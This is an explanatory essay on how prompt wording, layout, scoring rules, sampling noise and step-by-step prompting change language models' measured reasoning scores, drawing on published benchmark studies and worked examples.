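# How the Choice of Elicitation Method Affects Measured Reasoning in Language Models

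## What a reasoning score measures, and how the prompt's author enters it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers and outside evaluators measure how well such a model reasons by giving it problems with known answers, in arithmetic, logic, science or everyday common sense, and counting how many it gets right. The count depends on the model, the problems and the *elicitation method*, which is everything the evaluator does to draw an answer from a given model. This includes the wording around each question, whether the model may work through a problem in writing before it answers, how long that writing may run, and whether the evaluator adjusts or trains the model beforehand. Often one person makes most of these choices, so a score that readers attribute to the model partly reflects that person's decisions.

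### From a question to a score

Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Harding and Sharadin start from the basic mechanism in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a philosophical account of what evaluators mean by ability. The core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens and rates how well each token in its vocabulary would fit next, giving each a number. To produce text, someone has to add a tokenizer, which cuts the input into tokens, and a decoding procedure, which turns the ratings into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the list and runs the function again.

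Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers to the same question. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right.

The prompt is the text that the model receives. Evaluators usually write a prompt template, a fixed text and layout into which they insert each question. A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right.

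GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems, includes a question about a man buying 16 glasses. One glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that, so the total is $64. Wang and Zhou (2024) gave this question to Google's PaLM-2 Large in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. With greedy decoding, the model answered "$60.00" and showed no working. When they made it begin with a less probable first token, it wrote out the calculation (16 glasses at full price, minus the discount on eight of them) and reached 64. Written reasoning that comes before the final answer is called a chain of thought.

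The PaLM-2 in that test was a base model, trained only to predict text. A base model given only a question may well continue the question instead of answering it. Developers make instruction-tuned models by training base models further to follow requests. They make reasoning models by training models to write long reasoning before every answer, even when nobody asks for it. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. An evaluator doesn't have to ask a reasoning model for a chain of thought, but still decides how many tokens the model may use for it.

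### The missing third term

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, write a score as a function of three things: a model, a test and the instruction template that carries the questions. The same notation works if the third term covers the whole elicitation method:

S(M, T, e) = the share of questions in test T that model M answers correctly under elicitation method e.

Harding and Sharadin count a model after further training as a new model, which is a reasonable convention if the developer did the training. But if the evaluator trains the model to measure it, the training should count as part of e.

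A headline score such as "model M scores 71% on test T" leaves out e. Readers can sometimes recover part of it, because benchmarks like BIG-bench and HELM come with one standard template per task. But Mizrahi and colleagues point out that the developers of LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose the templates behind their published results, which date from 2023 or earlier. Incomplete reporting has continued since then. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic evaluations, found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. The US standards agency NIST described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026.

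### Four quantities under one name

An evaluator who says "the model's score" may mean any of four things, which can rank the same models differently. In an invented example, two models, Alder and Birch, take a test of 1,000 questions under three prompts, then take it again after both have had the same training on similar questions. On a test of this length, chance moves a single score by about three points either way.

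| Invented scores, in per cent | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1: the bare question | 62 | 40 |
| Prompt 2: the question and a request to reason step by step | 64 | 58 |
| Prompt 3: the same request and three worked examples | 66 | 79 |
| Average of the three prompts | 64 | 59 |
| Best of the three prompts | 66 | 79 |
| Prompt 1, after the same training for both | 83 | 83 |

Most reports give the score under one fixed prompt, S(M, T, e₀). A user who will work with exactly that prompt can tell from this score what to expect. Alder leads by 22 points under Prompt 1, but Birch leads by 13 under Prompt 3, and a reader who sees only one of these results cannot infer the other.

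The average over a set of reasonable prompts puts Alder ahead of Birch, 64 to 59. Mizrahi and colleagues think developers should routinely report this average for new models, since it reflects how well a model performs when people phrase the same request differently. But the score still depends on an author's judgment, because somebody has to decide which prompts are reasonable. If that person drops Prompt 1 as too bare to be a fair test, Birch leads 68.5 to 65.

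The best reachable score is the maximum of S over all available methods, and judging by three prompts, Birch wins easily on this measure. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum to someone building a product around a fixed template, who is free to search for the wording that suits each model. Because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, they advise checking the winning prompt on fresh questions. That check can't show whether an untried prompt would do better, and a fourth prompt might have raised Alder's score to 85. A search therefore gives only a lower bound on the best reachable score, and how close that bound comes depends on the searcher's skill and patience.

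The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under one method and its score under a better one. Between Prompt 1 and Prompt 3, the gap is 39 points for Birch and 4 for Alder.

The last row of the table is the score after equal training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, call this "model potential" and contrast it with performance out of the box. Equal training is useful because some developers have already trained their models on material that resembles the test. When Zhang and colleagues gave 61 models the same preparation for each of 24 benchmarks, the benchmarks' rankings of the models became much more similar. The average rank correlation (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation) rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which is good evidence that unequal preparation was distorting the original rankings. But the evaluator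 still has to choose the training data. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), the same base model can perform substantially differently depending on which reasoning data set the evaluator trains it on.

Reversals like the one between Alder and Birch occur in practice. On a task of picking the word that rhymes with another, Mizrahi and colleagues found that Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first among 16 models, with 74% correct, when each model got its best prompt. Their average scores over all the paraphrases of the instruction were 17% and 15%. These models are small by today's standards, and current ones may not show swings this large. The point about definitions still applies, because an evaluator has to pick one of the four quantities for any model.

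### How a prompt pushes a score up or down

A prompt can lower a model's score by requiring a skill other than the reasoning being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether models are sensitive to grammar. One way to test this is to show a model two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask which is better, 1 or 2. Another is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, without asking for a judgement. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Judging sentences on request is a separate skill, and a model can lack it but still track subject-verb agreement well.

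It is harder to say which demands are extra in a test of reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter-string analogies, puzzles that require applying a change made in one string of letters to another. Models did well on the ordinary alphabet and worse on a shuffled one. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop to mean that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about whether counting is part of analogical reasoning or an extra demand, and running the same test again will not settle that.

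Giving a model too little room to write has a similar effect. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who fails a problem in mental arithmetic but solves it at once with pen and paper. In all these cases the score understates what the model can do, but the score alone doesn't show by how much. *The Elicitation Game*, a conference paper on methods for drawing out hidden abilities, notes that "previously latent capabilities" have come to light in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release.

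A prompt can also raise a score by supplying part of the solution. One of Wang and Zhou's tasks asks whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year, and earlier work had found that models did no better than chance when asked directly. If the prompt's author adds an instruction to recall the birth year and then check whether it is even, the model still has to know the year and follow the instruction, but the author has done most of the reasoning by breaking the question into those two steps. Wang and Zhou argue that worked examples in a prompt can have the same effect. Their base models rarely produced a useful chain of thought unaided on complex, artificial tasks, and Wang and Zhou concluded that the examples for these tasks were "teaching" the models a method, which the models then mostly imitated.

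In the extreme case, the prompt contains the answer. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct but is no evidence that the model added the numbers. Their test for such cases is whether the answer changes when a relevant detail changes, such as 23 becoming 24, and stays the same when an irrelevant one changes, such as "+" becoming "plus". This test exposes an answer supplied by the prompt, but it is much weaker at detecting a supplied method. A model that follows the prompt author's method for birth years will also respond correctly to a new celebrity or a new phrasing, so it passes. To learn how much the method contributed, the evaluator has to run the test again without it.

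A prompt can also distort a comparison between models, even if it is not especially weak or especially generous. An author who edits a prompt until it works on one model and then runs it on five others has tailored it only to the first. One apparently fair solution is to give every model the same prompt, as the HELM benchmark deliberately does. Harding and Sharadin argue that the same conditions can hold one model back more than another, so a fair comparison looks for the conditions under which each model does best, excluding those that give the answer away.

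An evaluator's choice of question format can favour newer models over older ones, even unintentionally. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares base models from before and after November 2023 on two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. In the standard format, where the evaluator checks which of several continuations the model assigns the highest probability, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed for the model to pick from, the newer models scored much higher. The most likely explanation is that the newer models had been trained on multiple-choice questions.

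Comparisons between models and people go wrong in the same way. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on deeply nested sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given only the test. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives this kind of mismatch as a reason for caution about comparing people with machines.

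### Whether a model has an ability "by itself"

Wang and Zhou argue for measuring reasoning without prompting techniques, which they say "often encode task-specific human priors", meaning the prompt author's own knowledge of how to do the task. When a model succeeds under such a prompt, an observer cannot separate what the human taught it from what it would have done alone. Wang and Zhou want to measure what the model can do alone, which they call intrinsic reasoning ability. They propose leaving out the instructions and looking at the less probable ways the model might have begun its answer.

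The opposing view is that nobody can remove the conditions, because without them there is no behaviour to measure. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model is only the function from tokens to ratings. The tokenizer, the decoding procedure and the prompt are all background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert examines a vase. Wang and Zhou's own experiment supports this view. They put every question into a "Q: … A:" format, since a base model would otherwise continue the question. They also had to decide how many alternative openings to inspect and how to choose among the resulting answers. Using greedy decoding, the default they criticise for hiding reasoning, is also a choice.

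If ability is always ability under some conditions, a definition has to specify those conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use a generous rule, by which a model can do a task if it does so reliably under at least some conditions. Because that rule would credit the model that outputs 57 on command, they count only outputs that are best explained as attempts at the task. The model has the ability if, under some conditions, its attempts reliably succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) specifies the conditions differently, counting a problem as within a model's capability when the chance of solving it within a fixed computing budget is above a chosen threshold. A different budget or threshold gives a different list of capabilities for the same model.

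Some researchers have tried to define a model's ability separately from its behaviour. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that a model's underlying competence, as opposed to its performance on a given occasion, lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text. This works for grammar, where the test is a choice between two given sentences, but less well for problems with several steps, because the probability of the right answer depends on the reasoning the model writes first, which depends on the prompt. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a more radical option, on which a model can add if any circuit inside it can add, whether or not that circuit is ever active. This definition doesn't depend on prompts, but it would credit a model with reasoning that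 never affects its answers, and few people who ask for a reasoning score want to know about that.

The opposing view seems right that there is no score at zero elicitation, so "intrinsic ability" cannot be the name of one. But a weaker form of Wang and Zhou's complaint still holds, because some conditions contain more information about the task than others. The layout "Q: … A:" is the same for questions about glasses and birth years and gives no hint about either, whereas an instruction to find the year and then check whether it is even includes the plan of the solution. A high score under the bare layout therefore supports a stronger claim about the model than the same score under that instruction. An evaluator has to give the model some help, but can state how much and keep it small.

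### Which error matters to whom

How much each kind of bias matters depends on what the score is for. When an evaluator is assessing whether a model is dangerous, an underestimate is the more serious error, because a user with a better prompt may later elicit abilities that the evaluator missed. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the search for dangerous capabilities as testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. A prompt full of expert advice is acceptable for this purpose, provided that the people who might misuse the model could write one too. The evaluator should aim for the best reachable score, and a low score is reassuring only to the extent that the evaluator tried hard to raise it.

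A buyer choosing between two models, or a scientist asking which training recipe gives better reasoning, can tolerate an error that affects every model equally. A prompt that lowers every model's score by 20 points preserves the ranking, though it would be useless for a risk assessment. An error of 5 points on only one model can reverse the buyer's decision. The buyer, unlike the risk assessor, also has a use for the average score across prompts, because a product that reaches 79% only with a prompt its users will never type will score lower in actual use. The scientist has more reason to want the models to have equal training, at least if the question is what they could learn to do rather than what they do as delivered.

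Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who study language models are quick to ask whether a success came from something other than ability, but much slower to ask the same about a failure. They attribute this to a reasonable wish not to read human qualities into machines. They argue that both success and failure are defeasible evidence, meaning that later findings can overturn either. The finding that overturns a failure is often that the model succeeds with a different prompt.

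## Choosing the wording and measuring how much it matters

An evaluator has to choose a template for putting questions to a model, and even well-known benchmarks have no single standard one. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists four popular evaluation libraries that each use a different template for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, even though every question comes with four fixed options. Only two of the four templates include an instruction to think step by step. The libraries' default temperatures, which set how much randomness goes into sampling, range from 0 to 1.

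Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, sometimes gets different scores from theirs. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a published score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. It attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

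### Running several templates

An evaluator can find out how much the template matters by changing it and measuring again. A basic version has five steps.

1. Write between five and a dozen templates that ask for the same thing, or have a language model paraphrase one. Vary the instruction, the layout, the option labels and the requested form of the answer, and note which template changes what.
2. Drop any template that gives help the others don't, such as a method for solving the problem.
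3. Run every template on the same questions, with the same model version, sampling settings and token limit.
4. Save the full replies, so that a second scoring rule can mark them later.
5. Report the mean accuracy, the standard deviation and the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. When comparing models, also report how often two models swap places from one template to another.

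The runs should be close together in time, because a developer can change a model without changing its name. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 scenarios wrong, and it failed each of the seven again in ten further attempts. By April, the model under that name got only one of the 68 wrong. An evaluator who ran one template in March and another in April could have mistaken this improvement for an effect of the wording.

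A dozen templates may be enough to measure how much the wording matters. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that 12 templates gave nearly the same variation and ranking stability as more than 100 on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark. A study of chain-of-thought gains, described later, used 24 templates.

The best template for one model is often not the best for another. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), different models had the same best template on only about 30% of data sets.

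The set of templates still reflects the phrasing of whoever wrote it. Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o write their paraphrases, which replaces the evaluator's phrasing with GPT-4o's. If all the templates resemble each other, the spread in scores will be small even if the model is sensitive to wording.

### Layout, separators and position

Older models could be very sensitive to layout alone. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates formats a reasonable person might choose. It can put "Passage:" in capitals, replace a line break with a double bar, or label options [A] instead of (A), while leaving the instruction and worked examples unchanged. They tested LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten randomly drawn formats for each task.

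The median spread was 7.5 points. The usually quoted figure of 76 points is LLaMA-2-13B's largest spread on any task. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, over a larger pool of 320 formats.

These spreads were large enough to change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under another format. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so two evaluators using different formats could have reached opposite conclusions, each supported by a significance test.

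*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an even smaller change, varying only the character that separates the solved examples many benchmarks put before the question. Across 30 characters, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of academic subjects, varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. The choice of character could put any of the three models in first place. A Llama model almost nine times larger than Llama-3.1-8B was no more robust to the choice.

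GPT-4o had the largest spread, 46 points, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?". Its average over the 30 characters was 69%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. These figures imply that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, so most separators made only a modest difference. Because the spread depends entirely on the two most extreme templates, it helps to report the standard deviation as well.

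The order of the examples can matter too. Lu and colleagues, cited by Su and colleagues, found that reordering the same examples caused large swings in accuracy and that the best order often didn't carry over to another model. Bertsch and colleagues later found that order mattered much less in models that can read long prompts, once the prompt held hundreds of examples.

Results for simple classification may not carry over to reasoning. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Putting the instruction before the text, instead of next to the place for the answer, lowered accuracy for all five of their main models by 6 to 47 points on two tasks that ask for the topic or sentiment of a short text. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change moved accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. They suggest, but didn't test,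 that a short sentence without an instruction beside it could be something to classify or something to continue, whereas a long question makes its own purpose clear.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Some of these spreads come from the scoring rule, which determines which answer the model gave. One common rule compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and ignores what it would have written. Another searches the written reply for a pattern, such as a capital letter at the start. Either rule can work with one template and fail with another.

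Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of such rules. They ran their 12 templates on seven models and scored the results twice, first with a conventional rule and then with a language model as judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and it assessed whether the reply matched the answer. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the conventional rule was to compare probabilities. Under that rule, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average rank correlation between templates for the four models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

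For example, one of the 12 templates asks for the reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token are poor evidence of which option it would pick.

A judge isn't always necessary, but a rule used in its place has to be able to parse the answers the template produces. For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the conventional rule extracts the final expression, simplifies it and checks whether it is equivalent to the correct one. The rank correlation on MATH was 0.96 with either this rule or a judge.

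But better scoring did not remove all the sensitivity to wording. On the harder GPQA Diamond, the rank correlation for the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for this benchmark, but that figure includes three stronger closed models. Adding models of very different strength raises a rank correlation even if the wording matters as much as before, because the weakest model will rank below the strongest under every template.

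Hua and colleagues had three students mark Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. So even when people did the marking, the verdict depended on the template for nearly half of the harder questions. The average score looks stable because these changes partly cancel out.

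Karmakar and Chatterjee found a scoring failure in their own test. Their rule for ARC-Challenge accepted a reply only if it, or its last line, began with the correct letter. Accuracy appeared to collapse under a template that asked the model to think step by step. They then rescored the same written reasoning by searching it for phrases such as "the correct answer is". Separately, they appended "final answer" to the reasoning and made the model choose one of the four letters.

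| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, in per cent | Other four templates, average | Step by step, original rule | Step by step, phrase search | Step by step, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75 | 10 | 71 | 73 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84 | 18 | 85 | 86 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 71 | 20 | 76 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B | 78 | 13 | 75 | 77 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90 | 10 | 71 | 90 |

With the forced letter, step-by-step reasoning makes almost no difference to four of these models and helps Gemma by 8 points. The original rule would have led an evaluator to conclude that reasoning severely hurts their performance. The phrase search also failed on Qwen, which often repeated itself until it reached the 256-token limit and so never stated an answer in the expected form.

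The collapsed scores should have raised suspicion immediately. All five were below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, and a model that reasons badly doesn't usually do worse than guessing. The models also came from five different developers, yet all their scores fell under the same template. An evaluator who has saved the replies can look for other signs by counting how often the rule finds no answer under each template and by reading 20 or 30 of the replies marked wrong. If a second rule gives a very different score for the same replies, at least one of the rules is faulty.

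Replies that end too early cause similar errors. In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 had by far the largest spread on ARC-Challenge, 57 points. Karmakar and Chatterjee allowed 32 tokens for an answer under the templates they compared. That is too few for a model that writes out its reasoning first, so cut-off replies probably explain much of the spread. The company that hosts a model can also cut replies short. Epoch AI found hosts that returned incomplete or empty replies, and one that never received the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels.

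An LLM judge also makes mistakes, so researchers need to check it against people. In Hua and colleagues' study, agreement between the judge and the students was 0.98 for ARC-Challenge but 0.67 for questions about stories, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The students also disagreed with each other more on the story questions.

### Separating the template from luck with the questions

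Even with perfect scoring, two templates will rarely get exactly the same score. Any benchmark is a sample of the questions somebody could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error measures how large that difference tends to be. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The true accuracy is within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%. At 77% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or 3.0 points. A six-point range is unremarkable with that much noise, and Epoch AI saw about as much variation when it repeated the same set-up. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical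 tests to compare results.

The formula overstates the uncertainty when templates are compared on the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises every template's score together. The comparison then depends on how often the templates disagree. Suppose only the first template is right on b questions and only the second is right on c questions. If b and c differ by more than about 2√(b + c), the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is roughly McNemar's test, which Sclar and colleagues used for their model comparisons.

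An invented example shows how to separate the two kinds of variation. An evaluator runs five templates on the same 400 questions and gets scores of 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78%. These scores have a variance of 10 squared points, or a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

Some of that variance is noise from individual questions flipping between right and wrong. If an average pair of templates disagrees on a share d = 12% of the questions, random flips would give the scores a variance of about d/(2n) = 0.12/800 = 0.00015, or 1.5 squared points. Subtracting this from the observed variance of 10 leaves 8.5 for real differences between templates, a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Repeating one template with fresh samples would show how many of the flips happen without any change in wording.

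The sample of questions also adds random error. At 74% on 400 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points, a variance of 4.8. To find how well the measured score predicts performance on new questions with a new template of the same kind, the evaluator adds this variance to the template variance and takes the square root. With one template, this gives √(8.5 + 4.8), or 3.6 points. With five templates, the template variance shrinks to a fifth, and the question variance falls to about 3.6 because some of the flips cancel out.

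| Standard error of the average score, in points | 400 questions | 4,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One template | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Five templates | 2.3 | 1.4 |

In this example, five templates on 400 questions take 2,000 answers and give a more precise result than one template on 4,000 questions. With a single template, the error stays at 2.9 points or more no matter how many questions the evaluator adds. The calculation assumes that the five templates are a fair sample of those people might use, which can't be checked with a formula.

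### Whether the best prompt stays the best

Noise is a bigger problem when picking the best prompt than when estimating an average. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. They tested three small models on five random subsets of the questions and checked whether the same prompt scored highest each time. The most frequent top prompt came first in one to four of the five subsets, depending on the model, benchmark and subset size.

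Larger subsets made the overall ranking of prompts more stable but did not reliably identify the best one. With 200 questions from GSM8K, the rankings for Phi-3-mini had an average correlation of 0.91, yet the most frequent winner came first in only two of five subsets. With 200 questions from MMLU, Mistral-7B had a different winner in each of five subsets. The bad prompts stayed at the bottom, but the top prompt varied because several good ones were too close to separate.

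Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest average score minus a penalty for erratic scores. In their 18 comparisons, this did better than choosing by the average alone six times, worse four times and the same eight times, a small improvement. It seems more sensible to treat the top prompts as tied. Automatic prompt search has the same problem, since it also chooses by noisy scores.

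Qwen2.5-7B scored between 23% and 35% on GSM8K in one 2026 study, even with prompts selected for doing well, and 88% in another. The cause is unknown, but a gap that large is a reason to check how each study extracted the model's answers.

### Rewording the questions themselves

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) keeps the template fixed and rewords the problems. A language model rewrote 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, for example by adding a persona or changing the order of the information. A second model discarded versions whose answer had changed, which left about 20 versions per problem. A third model judged the replies of the eight open models being tested.

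Phi-4 got 93% on GSM8K with the original wording. It solved only 38% of the problems in every version of the wording, but solved 99% in at least one. Across all models and benchmarks, the gap between these worst and best cases averaged 75 points.

Much of that gap comes from counting so many versions. A model that has a 95% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, would get all 20 versions right on only 36% of problems (0.95²⁰). The worst case falls and the best case rises as versions are added, so neither is comparable to the spread between templates. Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. This is nearly inevitable, because a model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points.

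Some rewordings consistently did more harm than others, which is better evidence of a real effect. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions made models miss 49% of the problems they had originally got right, while adding white space made them miss 12%. The ranking of rewordings by harm was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, which random errors would not produce.

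But some rewordings may have damaged the problem itself. In the paper's abridged example, the original gives the thicknesses of four books, while the reworded version is a string of questions without the measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, which was correct if the full version also left out the measurements. No person checked the rewordings. When Thakur and colleagues used other models to write, filter and judge them, the share of problems whose answers went from right to wrong fell from 46% to as low as 34%.

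### Current reasoning models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small or older models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, under three prompts. The first contained only the question. The second told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and gave it a method for eliminating wrong answers. The third told the model to reply with only a letter.

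| Accuracy on 1,037 LSAT questions, in per cent | Question only | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

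None of the eight models showed a significant difference between the prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also showed that any difference was smaller than two points. Repeating the test changed scores at least as much as changing the prompt did. In a separate run with five samples per question, GPT-5's first answers scored 97.3%, further from 98.8% than either of its other scores in the table.

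One reason for this stability is that the letter-only prompt restricts the reply but not the reasoning before it. Another is that the test is easy for the larger models. At 98%, a better prompt can barely raise their scores, and a clumsy one may do no harm on such easy questions.

That second explanation doesn't apply to the two small models at the bottom of the table, whose averages could have risen or fallen substantially. The averages hardly changed, although the models' answers to individual questions were inconsistent. When Ku sampled five answers to each question, the models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% and 45% of the questions.

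The small models also show how a short test can mislead. On the most recent LSAT, which has only 77 questions, the distilled Llama model scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts, with a p-value of 0.01. An evaluator who used only that test would have recommended the letter-only prompt, but the difference disappeared on the 1,037 questions.

*CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions and newer models. It generated counting problems, such as how many ways books can be arranged under certain conditions, and compared the original wording with a more natural rewrite. A solver checked that both versions had the same answer. GPT-5.5 scored 92.6% on the originals and 94.6% on the rewrites, while GPT-5.1 scored 82.3% and 80.3%. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed by less than two points.

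Individual answers were less stable than these averages. GPT-5.1 solved both versions of 74.2% of the problems and only one version of about 14%. GPT-5.5, the stronger model, solved only one version of about 3.5%. A second run on the original wording would show how many of these changes happen even without rewording.

For current reasoning models, rewording a prompt without changing the task seems to move average scores by a couple of points at most, at least on problems with a single checkable answer. Instructions that change how the model approaches the task can change scores much more. Simpson and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 was missing valid exemptions in their nested rules, so they prompted it to consider each exemption separately. Missed exemptions fell from seven to four, but the model now granted 20 that didn't apply, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

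Prompt format can still affect scores. Simpson and colleagues compared three frontier models with their company's rule-checking system on nine tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. GPT-5.4's low scores made the company's system look better, but the researchers attribute the model's largest deficits mainly to its sensitivity to prompt format.

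## Asking for step-by-step reasoning

When asked for step-by-step reasoning, a model writes out a solution before it gives an answer. In 2022, such requests more than doubled some models' scores on word problems. Developers have since trained many models to reason in writing without being asked, so evaluators can no longer assume that asking helps.

### Two ways of asking

An evaluator can show the model solved questions that include the working, which is called few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, or add a short instruction such as "Let's think step by step", which is called zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. A "shot" is a solved example. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the few-shot method, and *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the zero-shot method.

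Wei and colleagues illustrate chain-of-thought prompting with a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model has to say how many apples the cafeteria has now.

| Method | What comes before the apple question | What comes after it |
|---|---|---|
| Example with the answer only | A question about a man with 5 tennis balls who buys two cans of 3, then "The answer is 11." | Nothing |
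| Worked example | The same question, then "He had 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11." | Nothing |
| Bare instruction | Nothing | "Let's think step by step." |

With the answer-only example, the model answered 27. With the worked example, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and got the correct answer, 9.

Kojima and colleagues' method takes two steps. First, the evaluator starts the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with its working. The evaluator then feeds everything back with a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model fills in the number. Prompts with worked examples don't need this second step, because the model copies the way the examples end. An evaluator who puts the first phrase in the user's message, instead of at the start of the model's answer, is testing a slightly different method.

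On GSM8K, the largest PaLM model scored 17.9% when given eight examples without reasoning and 56.9% when the same examples included reasoning. Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, on the same benchmark. Its score rose from 10.4% to 40.7% with only an instruction to reason step by step, and to 48.7% with eight worked examples. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, its score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% with the instruction and to 93.0% with the examples.

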